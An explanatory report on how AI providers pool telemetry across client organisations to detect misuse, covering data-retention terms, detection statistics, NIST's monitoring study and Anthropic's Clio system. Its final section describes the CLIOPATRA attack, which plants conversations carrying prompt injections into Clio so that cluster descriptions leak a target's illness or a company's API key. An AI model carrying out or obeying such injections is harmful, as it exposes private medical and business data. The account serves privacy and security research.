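# Pooled monitoring of deployed AI systems: detecting risks across many client organisations

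## What providers can see after deployment, and when pooling helps

Many organisations that use advanced AI buy access to a model from a provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, rather than running one themselves. A bank's call-centre software, for example, might send requests to a provider's model over the internet. The bank is then a client organisation, one of thousands that may use the same model. Pooled monitoring means examining records from many clients together to find misuse, attacks and faults that no single client could recognise. If forty banks each receive a similar attempt to trick a chatbot into revealing account details in the same week, each bank sees an oddity, and only someone who holds all forty records can see what looks like a campaign.

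Pooled monitoring relies on telemetry, the data that a deployed system records automatically while it runs. Pooled telemetry is telemetry from several client organisations, analysed together. The contract terms and the way each client accesses the model determine how much telemetry a provider can pool. Whether pooling helps depends on how widely the harm has spread.

### Kinds of telemetry

The most revealing telemetry is content, meaning the prompts a client sends, including attached documents, and the model's outputs. When the model works as an agent, that is, when it can act through software tools, the record also includes tool calls, which are its requests to run a program, query a database or send an email. Telemetry also covers basic facts about each request, such as which account made it, when, to which version of the model, and how many tokens (the word fragments providers count to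 measure use) it used. Other telemetry comes from judging the content. It includes scores from safety classifiers, which are automated models that rate prompts or outputs for signs of harm, and feedback from users who click a thumbs-down button.

Providers' terms treat customer content differently from account and usage data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. It classes account details, usage statistics and billing information separately as "system data", which it defines as containing no customer content. A client can arrange for OpenAI to store its content in Europe, but this does not cover system data.

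### One request and the records it leaves

An insurance company's claims handlers might use an assistant that runs on Anthropic's model, Claude, accessed through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that offers models from several providers. When a handler asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe, the insurer's application adds its own instructions and the text of the policy to the question, then sends it all to Bedrock. Bedrock checks the insurer's credentials, runs the model and returns an answer, which the application shows to the handler.

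The insurer can record the most. It knows which handler asked, whether a supervisor overruled the answer and whether the customer later disputed the claim. It can also have AWS log each call to storage in the insurer's own cloud account. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, each entry includes the time, the account, the caller's identity, the model, the full request and response, and the token counts. This logging is off until the client turns it on, and it does not cover every way of calling Bedrock, so a client that has never checked may find after an incident that it has no logs.

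Every request passes through AWS's systems, but what AWS keeps varies by model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company stores nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the client chooses. Unless the client has qualified for an exemption, it keeps prompts and outputs from the newer Claude Fable 5 and its two successors for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

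Anthropic, which made the model, can record the least on this route. AWS's *Data protection* explains that providers have no access to Bedrock logs or customers' prompts because AWS copies their software into accounts that the Bedrock team operates and providers cannot enter. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported an exception for that model, but by November AWS was passing no client content to providers. Providers might still receive totals. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* reserved a right to "compile and share anonymized classifier metrics" with the companies whose models it hosts, but the November version omits that line.

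The same insurer would leave different records on a different cloud. Microsoft sells Claude through a service called Foundry, where Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Microsoft's Azure machines. Prompts and outputs stay on Azure, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists safety classifier scores, identifiers and usage data among the records that go to Anthropic's own systems. Google Cloud offers Claude in two versions, one that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names whichever company runs the service as the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a client's behalf.

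| Route to the model | Who runs the model | What the provider can record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, account data and classifier scores, within the limits of the contract |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data; content stays on Azure, where Anthropic can review what its safety systems flag |
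| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No prompts, outputs or Bedrock logs |
| Downloaded model on the client's machines | The client | Nothing |

The last row concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A client that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has no account to inspect, no traffic to score and no way to cut anyone off. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could in principle monitor its use. However, AWS stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models under a rule that excludes OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models.

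Even on its own service, a provider sees requests without the context needed to interpret them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public service, which thousands of customers use, and had Claude rate each one for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions, so it studied each action in isolation. It could not tell whether a trade that Claude ordered went through, or whether someone at the client checked the work afterwards. One of the riskiest groups of actions, with an average risk score of 6.0, consisted of backdoors for stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary software features. Anthropic believed that many actions of this sort were security tests, but the clients who ran those agents would have known whether they were.

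Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own programming tool, where the traffic is less varied than across its wider services. Privacy rules also prevented its staff from reading the underlying records to check the model's ratings. The finding that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way is therefore one model's estimate from partial evidence.

### Zero data retention

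Some clients negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing a request. The provider's computers must still read each prompt to answer it, and a safety classifier can score the text during processing, but the provider cannot review the text later.

Zero data retention agreements have exceptions. Anthropic keeps safety classifier results under these agreements. If its automated systems flag a conversation, it may also keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. The agreements also usually exclude features that need storage, such as batch processing, where a client submits jobs in bulk and collects the results later.

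ZDR therefore limits some kinds of pooled monitoring more than others. A provider that keeps classifier results can still count alarms across all its clients. It usually cannot reread the conversations behind minor alarms, or behind requests that set off no alarm, to find out whether one person wrote them all. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that safety systems compatible with ZDR had until then judged each interaction individually, while some attackers probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its newest models unless a client has a special arrangement, a rule that led to a dispute with business customers in 2026.

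### Adding records up, or linking them

Counting alarms is a form of aggregate analysis, which reports only totals or group summaries and does not identify accounts. Anthropic's Clio, which summarises conversations in groups, is another example. Record linkage connects individual records across sessions, accounts or clients when they appear to come from the same actor. Linkage intrudes more on clients' confidentiality, so it is important to know when totals are enough, which a small calculation can show.

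Suppose that each of N clients sees b odd events a month by pure chance. An odd event might be a prompt that asks the assistant for another customer's file. If such events arrive independently, their monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, and the typical size of its random swings (the standard deviation) is the square root of the average. Now a campaign begins and adds s extra events at each of k clients. At one affected client, the extra events measured against the usual swing come to

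s / √b

The pooled total has a chance average of Nb, so its usual swing is √(Nb), and the campaign adds ks events to it. The pooled signal is

ks / √(Nb)

Suppose b is 2, s is 1 and N is 100. An affected client then expects three odd events in the month instead of two, a signal of 0.71 standard deviations. That is too weak to act on, since a client with no attacker sees three or more in about a third of months. If the campaign reaches all 100 clients, the pooled total rises from about 200 to about 300. Its standard deviation is normally only about 14, so the signal is 7.1, far more than chance would plausibly produce. But if the campaign reaches only five clients, the total rises from 200 to 205 and the signal is 0.35, half the signal in each affected client's own records, because the other 95 clients add only noise.

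Dividing one formula by the other shows that the pooled total detects a campaign better than one affected client's own view only when k is greater than √N. With 100 clients, a campaign must hit more than 10 of them, and with 10,000 clients, more than 100. A larger pool can therefore reveal a campaign that affects a smaller share of clients, 1% instead of 10%, but a campaign against a small, fixed number of targets becomes harder to find in the total as the provider gains clients.

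The figure of 7.1 is also a best case, because it assumes that chance events at different clients are independent. A news story or a change to the model can push the counts up everywhere in the same month. If shared causes typically move all the counts together by 20%, the pooled total swings by about 42 events instead of 14. The signal from a campaign against all 100 clients then drops to 2.4, and adding more clients would raise it only slightly.

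The campaign against five clients is lost in the total count, so the provider needs linkage to detect it. Suppose the five extra events share a trait, perhaps a strange turn of phrase or the same payment card, that only one chance event in a thousand has. Among the 200 chance events in a month, the provider would expect 0.2 with that trait, and the probability of finding five or more by luck is about two in a million. Even a provider that checks a thousand equally rare traits every month would see such a coincidence only about once in 37 years.

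To do this, the provider must hold individual records detailed enough to match, from clients who may have paid for terms that prevent it. Shared traits can also have innocent causes. Two companies may have bought the same software with the same built-in instructions, or their staff may connect through the same network service. In those cases, the odds above do not apply. A match alone justifies further investigation, but it is a poor reason to close an account.

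### Rare harms and false alarms

Both methods usually start from a classifier's flags, and when harm is rare, most flags are wrong even if the classifier is very good. Suppose that a provider scans 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier flags 99% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The provider can expect to flag nearly all 10 harmful conversations, but also about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right.

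Pooling more traffic does not improve the ratio of true flags to false ones. If the share of harmful conversations stays the same, ten times as many conversations produce ten times as many of both. People or automated systems have to sort these flags, so privacy terms affect accuracy when they limit human review. Microsoft lets some customers of its Azure OpenAI service opt out of human review, but warns that without it the detection of abuse "may be less accurate".

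Linking flags to accounts can help far more than a slightly better classifier. Suppose the million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with ten each, and one account is responsible for all ten harmful conversations. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least three flags, the guilty account is almost certain to qualify. The chance that any innocent account qualifies is about 1% if false flags are randomly distributed. In practice, they cluster in certain accounts, because a security researcher or a crime novelist may trigger the classifier every working day. An attacker who spreads the ten conversations over ten accounts also stays under the threshold until the provider links those accounts to each other.

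### What practitioners told NIST

Such calculations assume that someone has the records and is allowed to combine them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined how far practice falls short of that in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), released in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The document draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One included 33 people from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and the largest 157 members of a NIST consortium. (Those figures add up to 216, although the document also gives the total as over 250.) NIST staff also reviewed published work, beginning with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the staff did the same with excerpts from the papers.

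The result is an organised collection of informed opinion. NIST did not record the workshops, so the anonymous quotations come from notes, and how often a problem comes up says little about how often it occurs. Within those limits the document offers a useful map. It divides the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories:

- functionality, whether the system still works as intended;
- operational, whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
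- human factors, how people and the system interact, including the quality of outputs;
- security, where the system is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance, whether it meets laws, standards and other rules;
- large-scale impacts, what it does to people's wellbeing more widely.

Pooling telemetry is most directly relevant to security and functionality, since one attacker or one faulty update can reach many clients at once. It is also relevant to a problem that Rao and colleagues class under large-scale impacts. They cite researchers who ask how a reporting system could capture harm spread so thinly that nobody can observe it in any individual case. The campaign against all 100 clients in the calculation above is an example of such harm, because each victim's signal is 0.71 and the harm can be detected only in the total.

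The document lists an "immature information sharing ecosystem" among the gaps that cut across all six categories. Participants asked how companies could share incidents across the industry, and some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Published work that Rao and colleagues cite describes the same gap for developers, who do not know how clients use their models unless the clients monitor that use and report back. Participants also saw little reason for companies to volunteer this information, because much of it is proprietary and incentives to report incidents are lacking. NIST's web summary, *New Report*, includes the sharing gap among its highlights.

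Rao and colleagues give less space to confidentiality, the obstacle that matters most for pooling. They quote two researchers, Pratt and Tanjaya, who point out that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that "privacy commitments to enterprise customers may block sharing information". Removing names does not fully solve the problem because, as other work in the review notes, timestamps and details of an agent's activities can be enough for an outsider to identify its user. NIST gives no figure for how often a confidentiality promise has stopped a company from sharing a warning, and companies that have kept quiet for that reason are unlikely to have said so publicly.

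## Clio: summarising millions of conversations without people reading them

Anthropic built Clio to study conversations that most of its staff are not allowed to read. The name stands for "Claude insights and observations", and the company now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a large sample of conversations and writes a short description of each, leaving out identifying details. Software sorts the descriptions into groups, and analysts see only the groups and their sizes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, reports tests of it and estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

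At that price, a provider can look for patterns nobody has defined in advance. In the earlier example of a campaign against five clients, the provider had to know which trait to match, such as a payment card. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can bring together requests with the same purpose even when they share few words.

### One conversation from start to finish

Suppose that Marta, who runs a bakery, pastes an angry online review into Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, and asks for help with a reply. The customer's wedding cake arrived damaged. Marta gives the customer's name and mentions being behind on the rent. A week later, her conversation is randomly selected for a Clio run.

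Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its length, language or purpose. A simple program counts the turns. For facets that require reading, Claude answers a fixed question, in this case what the user is asking for. Claude is instructed to use at most two sentences and no names, places or other proper nouns. The answer might be that the user wants to draft a polite reply to a complaint about a damaged order. This leaves out the names, as well as the rent, which has no bearing on the question.

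A second, much smaller language model converts that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers treated as a position in space. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby positions. Marta's request is close to one about a bad hotel review and far from one about a wedding cake recipe.

Clio then groups the positions by k-means clustering, where k is the number of groups. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its members, reassigns the conversations and repeats until little changes. Each round reduces the total squared distance between conversations and their centres,

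Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the position of conversation i and μᵢ is the centre of its cluster. Every conversation ends up in some cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample.

Marta's cluster might hold 340 conversations from 310 accounts. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Without the minimum on accounts, one busy user could fill a cluster alone.

Next, Claude names and describes each surviving cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. It might call this one "Write replies to negative customer reviews".

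In an automated privacy audit, Claude then rates each name and description from 1 to 5. A 1 could identify a person, a 2 could identify a particular organisation, and a 3 narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score below 3. The name above would score 5, but "Write replies to complaints about Marta's Oven" would score 2 at best, so Clio would remove its cluster.

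A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader headings for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates and files every cluster under the heading that fits best. Marta's cluster might go under "Write customer service messages", and that heading under "Help run a small business". An analyst who opens Marta's cluster sees its description, its size and breakdowns by other facets such as language. In the research version, the analyst cannot open Marta's conversation.

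### What the 2024 tests measured

To test whether Clio could recover a known mix of topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between topics.

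The test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because Clio received the correct list of subjects before the final step. An analyst looking for an unknown form of misuse has no such list. When Clio created its own headings for the same conversations, most were sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technology troubleshooting.

Reviewers also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Errors usually occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Across 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

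For privacy, the team ran an automated auditor on 5,000 conversations and counted ratings of 1 or 2 as private information.

| Stage | What the auditor rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before processing | Raw conversations | About 10% contained private information |
| After extracting facets | Claude's summaries | About 1.5% contained private information |
| After describing clusters | Names and descriptions visible to analysts | None; almost all scored 5 and a few scored 4 |

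In that sample, roughly 500 conversations contained private information, and 75 summaries still did. The last row counts clusters instead of conversations, so it is not directly comparable with the rows above it.

The auditor was also a Claude model. It gave the right verdict on 98% of a test set of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details. Its 2% error rate was higher than the 1.5% it was measuring, although Tamkin and colleagues had made the test deliberately hard. If Claude failed to recognise a detail as private when summarising, it might also miss it when auditing, and they acknowledge that such correlated failures could happen. They offer no formal privacy guarantee, such as differential privacy, because these guarantees are difficult to apply to free text.

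All these figures describe the 2024 system, which ran on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has since changed the models and at least one of the safeguards. The 2024 paper listed the lack of any analysis by geography as a safeguard, but the data Anthropic gave Stanford researchers in 2026 included clusters for 153 countries.

### Safety work and the route back to accounts

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum cluster size or the privacy audit. Authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic also distinguishes between the two versions in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, where it promises that research runs never analyse a specific customer's behaviour.

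Detecting coordinated accounts is the clearest case for pooling. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post published with the paper, dates the discovery to late September 2024. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Clio also drew attention to several high-traffic accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

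Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these groups used formats that would have evaded simpler text-matching tools. They do not report how many accounts were involved, how many suspicious clusters proved innocent or how many campaigns Clio missed. The cases show that Clio can find coordinated abuse, but its detection rate can't be calculated from them.

All three investigations required linking conversations to account records. A cluster of similar requests might come from one spammer with many accounts or from students with the same homework, and investigators could only tell which by checking those records. A small number of designated Trust and Safety staff, who enforce Anthropic's usage rules, therefore read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic did not let Clio's output trigger bans automatically.

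Anthropic also used Clio to watch for problems it had not anticipated. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did this. Staff used the results to adjust safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules.

Before the 2024 US elections, Claude selected conversations that touched on US politics or voting, Clio clustered them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and some account removals. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. Staff could spot a new pattern from cluster descriptions alone, but they had to link clusters back to accounts before they could remove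 anyone.

By the 2026 midterms, Anthropic was publishing rates as well as examples. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke the election rules. In a sample of that size, 0.002% is at most about five conversations. Chance could easily have made it two or ten, and a model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000 would account for half of the total. The figure supports the claim that such requests were rare in the sample, but it is too imprecise to show whether misuse was rising. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day concerned elections or voting, and it also describes misuse as rare.

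Checking safety classifiers required the least intrusion. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample of 500,000 a concern score from 1 to 5, and the team compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements showed where to look for errors:

- Clusters with high concern scores but few flags suggested missed harm. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.
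- Clusters with many flags but low concern scores suggested false positives. These included job seekers' CVs, which are full of personal details, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

This comparison needs only cluster averages, so it could run without identifying an account. However, it assumes Claude's concern scores are correct. Claude's scores and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 on a set of 200 conversations. That is strong agreement, but some of the apparent classifier errors could still be Claude's.

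Like Anthropic's study of tool calls, Clio cannot show what happened outside the conversation. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting reports from people who believe an AI system has caused them a problem. They argue that these reports provide different insights from clustering every chat, because each report highlights behaviour that somebody found problematic.

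### Three outside teams and 750,000 conversations

For its first two years, almost everything the public knew from Clio came from Anthropic's own analyses. In February 2026, the company began a pilot with three outside groups, which it announced that August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A Stanford University laboratory studied how people work with Claude, and an Oxford University laboratory studied how they feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time Claude Code saves its users.

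The researchers wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them, returning only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic could review the write-ups for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic also withheld or edited some clusters, mainly those describing how users had evaded its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), this affected 1.8% to 3.33% of the clusters staff reviewed in each study. Anthropic shared most clusters describing misuse, but outsiders studying how attackers get past safeguards would have lost the clusters most relevant to their work.

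Only Stanford had published a full paper by November. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that 49.7% of 249,834 conversations contained some form of friction, such as a misunderstood request. The reliability of such a number depends on whether Claude applied the question as the researchers intended, and they had little opportunity to check.

For each question, the Stanford team labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared its labels with Claude's. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the prompts until agreement reached 100%. Because the team tuned the prompts on the same conversations it tested them on, that score is weak evidence of how well they would work on new ones. A further run on 10,000 WildChat conversations checked whether the answers varied enough to be useful,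 but not whether they were correct.

WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic wrote, "Because no one can read the underlying conversations, these errors are hard to catch." The company removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

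Its guidance to the researchers explains how such errors arise. If a question demands an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one. For example, if asked about each user's attitude to running, it might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers to sit still. Similarly, if asked about problems, Claude will find some fault in an ordinary conversation unless the prompt lets it answer that there was none.

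The labelling prompt adds its own bias. It instructs Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps reveal real harms but also makes minor ones sound serious. For example, Claude may describe a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against treating cluster sizes as measures of how common a harm is, and notes that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. A safety team can trace a misleading cluster back to the conversations and correct the mistake, but outside researchers cannot.

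### The Imperial College audit

Before releasing the data, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. The specialists had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credit (with more available on request) and a written threat model listing the harms to look for. One such harm was linking a recognisable organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product.

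According to Anthropic, they identified no users and found no breach of the threat model. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. Many unrelated people used that software, so the link exposed none of them. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to copy such phrases.

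The threat model excludes some forms of leakage. For example, if a cluster of 100 conversations is reported as 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", with the third category withheld for being too small, a reader can work out by subtraction that one conversation was "high". Anthropic does not count this as a harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation.

The company also assumed that an attacker would work only from the published data. It considered attackers who plant their own conversations to push a target into a revealing cluster, but judged this too difficult to be a serious risk. Researchers have designed an attack on Clio, called CLIOPATRA, that relies on planted conversations.

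### Why the results say little about client organisations

The pilot used no data from Team or Enterprise customers, which buy Claude subscriptions for their staff, or from API customers, whose software sends requests to Claude. The 2024 paper's published results excluded the same groups. Even METR's study of programming used only individual subscribers who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data.

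The exclusion kept clients' work away from the outside researchers, but it also means the studies provide no direct evidence about attacks on business systems, such as a malicious document that hijacks an insurer's claims assistant. Anthropic has published at least one total that includes business traffic. *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at less than 0.5% of use across Claude.ai and Anthropic's API products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. A client cannot tell from such a total whether an attack is spreading among similar companies.

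In 2024, Anthropic said it also ran Clio on part of the client traffic to its own API for safety investigations, but it restricted the results to authorised staff and did not publish them. It excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. If a campaign hits ten clients and eight are excluded, Clio can cluster conversations from at most two.

The privacy results do not carry over to business data either. Clio requires each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts, but a law firm with 200 employees on Claude could meet that minimum alone, and the cluster's description might then reveal the firm's work. An API client, by contrast, may send the requests of thousands of customers through one account. A minimum for business data would have to count organisations rather than accounts.

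The Imperial team recognised a software project, so a client's internal tool might be identifiable too. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely, partly because the pilot excluded business customers, but that reason would no longer apply if Anthropic extended the programme to them.

### Minimum cluster size and small campaigns

A minimum cluster size protects Marta's privacy because a description shared by 310 accounts reveals little about any one of them. If her conversation formed its own cluster, the description might mention a ruined wedding cake, and a neighbour who knew about the cake could work out who had asked for help. The minimum also hides an attacker who uses only a few accounts.

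Suppose Claude.ai handles 10 million conversations in a week and Clio samples 250,000 of them, or one in 40. A fraudster runs 400 accounts, each holding one conversation that week. The sample will contain about ten of those conversations. If a cluster must include at least 25 accounts, Clio will discard the fraudster's cluster even if it has grouped the conversations perfectly. The cluster would have an even chance of appearing if the fraudster ran about 1,000 accounts. If Anthropic raised the minimum to 100 to protect privacy, the fraudster would have to run about 4,000 accounts for the cluster to have the same chance.

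Removing the minimum, as the safety version does, solves only part of the problem. The k-means algorithm may put the ten conversations into a cluster with 100 similar but innocent ones. Claude names the cluster after reading 50 randomly chosen summaries, of which only four or five would come from the fraudster. Its instructions call for a name that reflects most of the summaries, so the name would probably not mention the campaign. Some small clusters in the 2026 data were similarly obscured when Anthropic merged groups that fell below its minimums, sometimes combining unrelated activities.

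A larger sample would catch more of the fraudster's conversations, and screening for a known type of fraud before clustering would remove many of the innocent ones. The election runs used such a screen, but screening works only when the provider already knows what subject to look for. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. They also keep the values of k secret, because an attacker could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity could take place without forming a distinct cluster. Client organisations therefore cannot estimate how large a campaign against them would have to be before Clio detected it.

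## An attack on Clio, and systems with formal privacy guarantees

Clio protects users through a series of imperfect safeguards, on the assumption that they are unlikely to all fail together. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could make them all fail at once by planting conversations. They conclude that only a mathematical guarantee offers reliable protection. Kairouz works at Google and helped design two systems with such guarantees, Urania and provably private insights.

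### Planting conversations around a target

Suppose an attacker wants to know what illness a coworker has. The attacker knows that the coworker is a 47-year-old man who gets short of breath, and guesses that he has asked a chatbot about it. In Annamalai and colleagues' threat model, the attacker also has a list of possible diseases, knows Clio's models and minimum cluster size, and can open a few accounts. The attacker can read the provider's published cluster descriptions, but not other users' conversations.

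The attacker writes conversations that resemble the one the colleague probably had, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. Each conversation also contains instructions to the models inside Clio (prompt injection). These instructions are meant to survive summarisation and make the model that describes the cluster include any medical history it finds there.

If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations. Alone, they fall short of the minimum and Clio discards them. If the colleague's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. The minimum is meant to protect the colleague, but in this attack it lets the attacker infer from the published description that the colleague's conversation joined the cluster.

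Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Each run mixed one target's invented medical chat with the planted chats and 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, and they tested 100 targets this way. Claude wrote the targets' chats from artificial patient records covering 47 diseases. The team built four versions of Clio, each using a different family of models. The version closest to Anthropic's used Claude 3 Haiku to write summaries, as Clio did in 2024. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe clusters because Anthropic had retired the model originally used for that step.

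### What the attack recovered

In the main version of the attack, the attacker guesses a disease only when a published description matches the target.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen version, although Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the right disease for 22% of all targets from age, gender and one symptom alone. The attack on the Claude version therefore reached few people, but the attacker could be confident about each one.

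The attack worked because Clio's first safeguard, a prompt telling the summarising model to leave out identifying details, did not remove all private information. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries still revealed the disease in 49% of the target chats and the gender in 53%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.5% from Anthropic's 2024 tests, because every target here was a medical chat and Annamalai and colleagues counted age, gender and disease as private. The prompt's examples of identifying details are names, places, phone numbers and email addresses. A diagnosis without a name can still be harmful if the reader already knows whom to look for.

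The privacy auditor had the same weakness. Annamalai and colleagues left it out of the main runs and tested it afterwards on 163 clusters from which they had extracted a disease. It rejected none of them and gave 57.7% the top privacy score, often on the grounds that the description contained no names or places.

The attack's success rate fell sharply as the dataset grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version named a disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% (two of the 100 targets) among 100,000. In a larger dataset, the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the target's cluster. Anthropic's 2026 studies used about 250,000 conversations each, more than the largest test of the attack. The attack worked better when the attacker knew more about the target, and with enough symptoms its success rate against the Qwen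 version approached 100%.

A smaller test, more relevant to client organisations, showed that the same method can expose a company's secrets. It used another 100 invented chats that asked for help building an app and included a company's name and its API key, the secret code that gives software access to a paid service. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered the key from 56% of chats in the Claude version. The chats asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it easier to extract.

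### Anthropic's response and the authors' reply

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic commented on the threat model's feasibility and acknowledged the overall risk of such attacks. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough, because filters miss some sensitive content and attackers can disguise their attacks.

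In August 2026, Anthropic published its view that planting conversations was "possible" but "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker would not know what question the researchers were asking, or when to plant conversations, because the company reveals a study's sampling window only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a cluster and pass both automated and human review.

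The Imperial College audit identified no users, but it did not test this attack because the auditors received finished clusters and could not plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues add that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, perhaps millions, and they cite Anthropic's September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious actors already do this.

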